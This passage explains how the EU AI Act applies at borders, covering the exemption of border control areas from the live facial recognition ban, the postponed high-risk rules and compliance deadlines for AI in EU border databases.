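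Another of the Act's main protections does not apply at borders. The Act bans police from using live facial recognition in publicly accessible spaces except for certain serious purposes, such as finding a missing person or preventing a terrorist attack. Its preamble says that border control areas do not count as publicly accessible.

The ban has applied since February 2025. The high-risk rules, including the two-person requirement, were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and the Council agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027. AI components of the Entry/Exit System and other large EU border databases must comply by the end of 2030 if the components enter service before August 2027.
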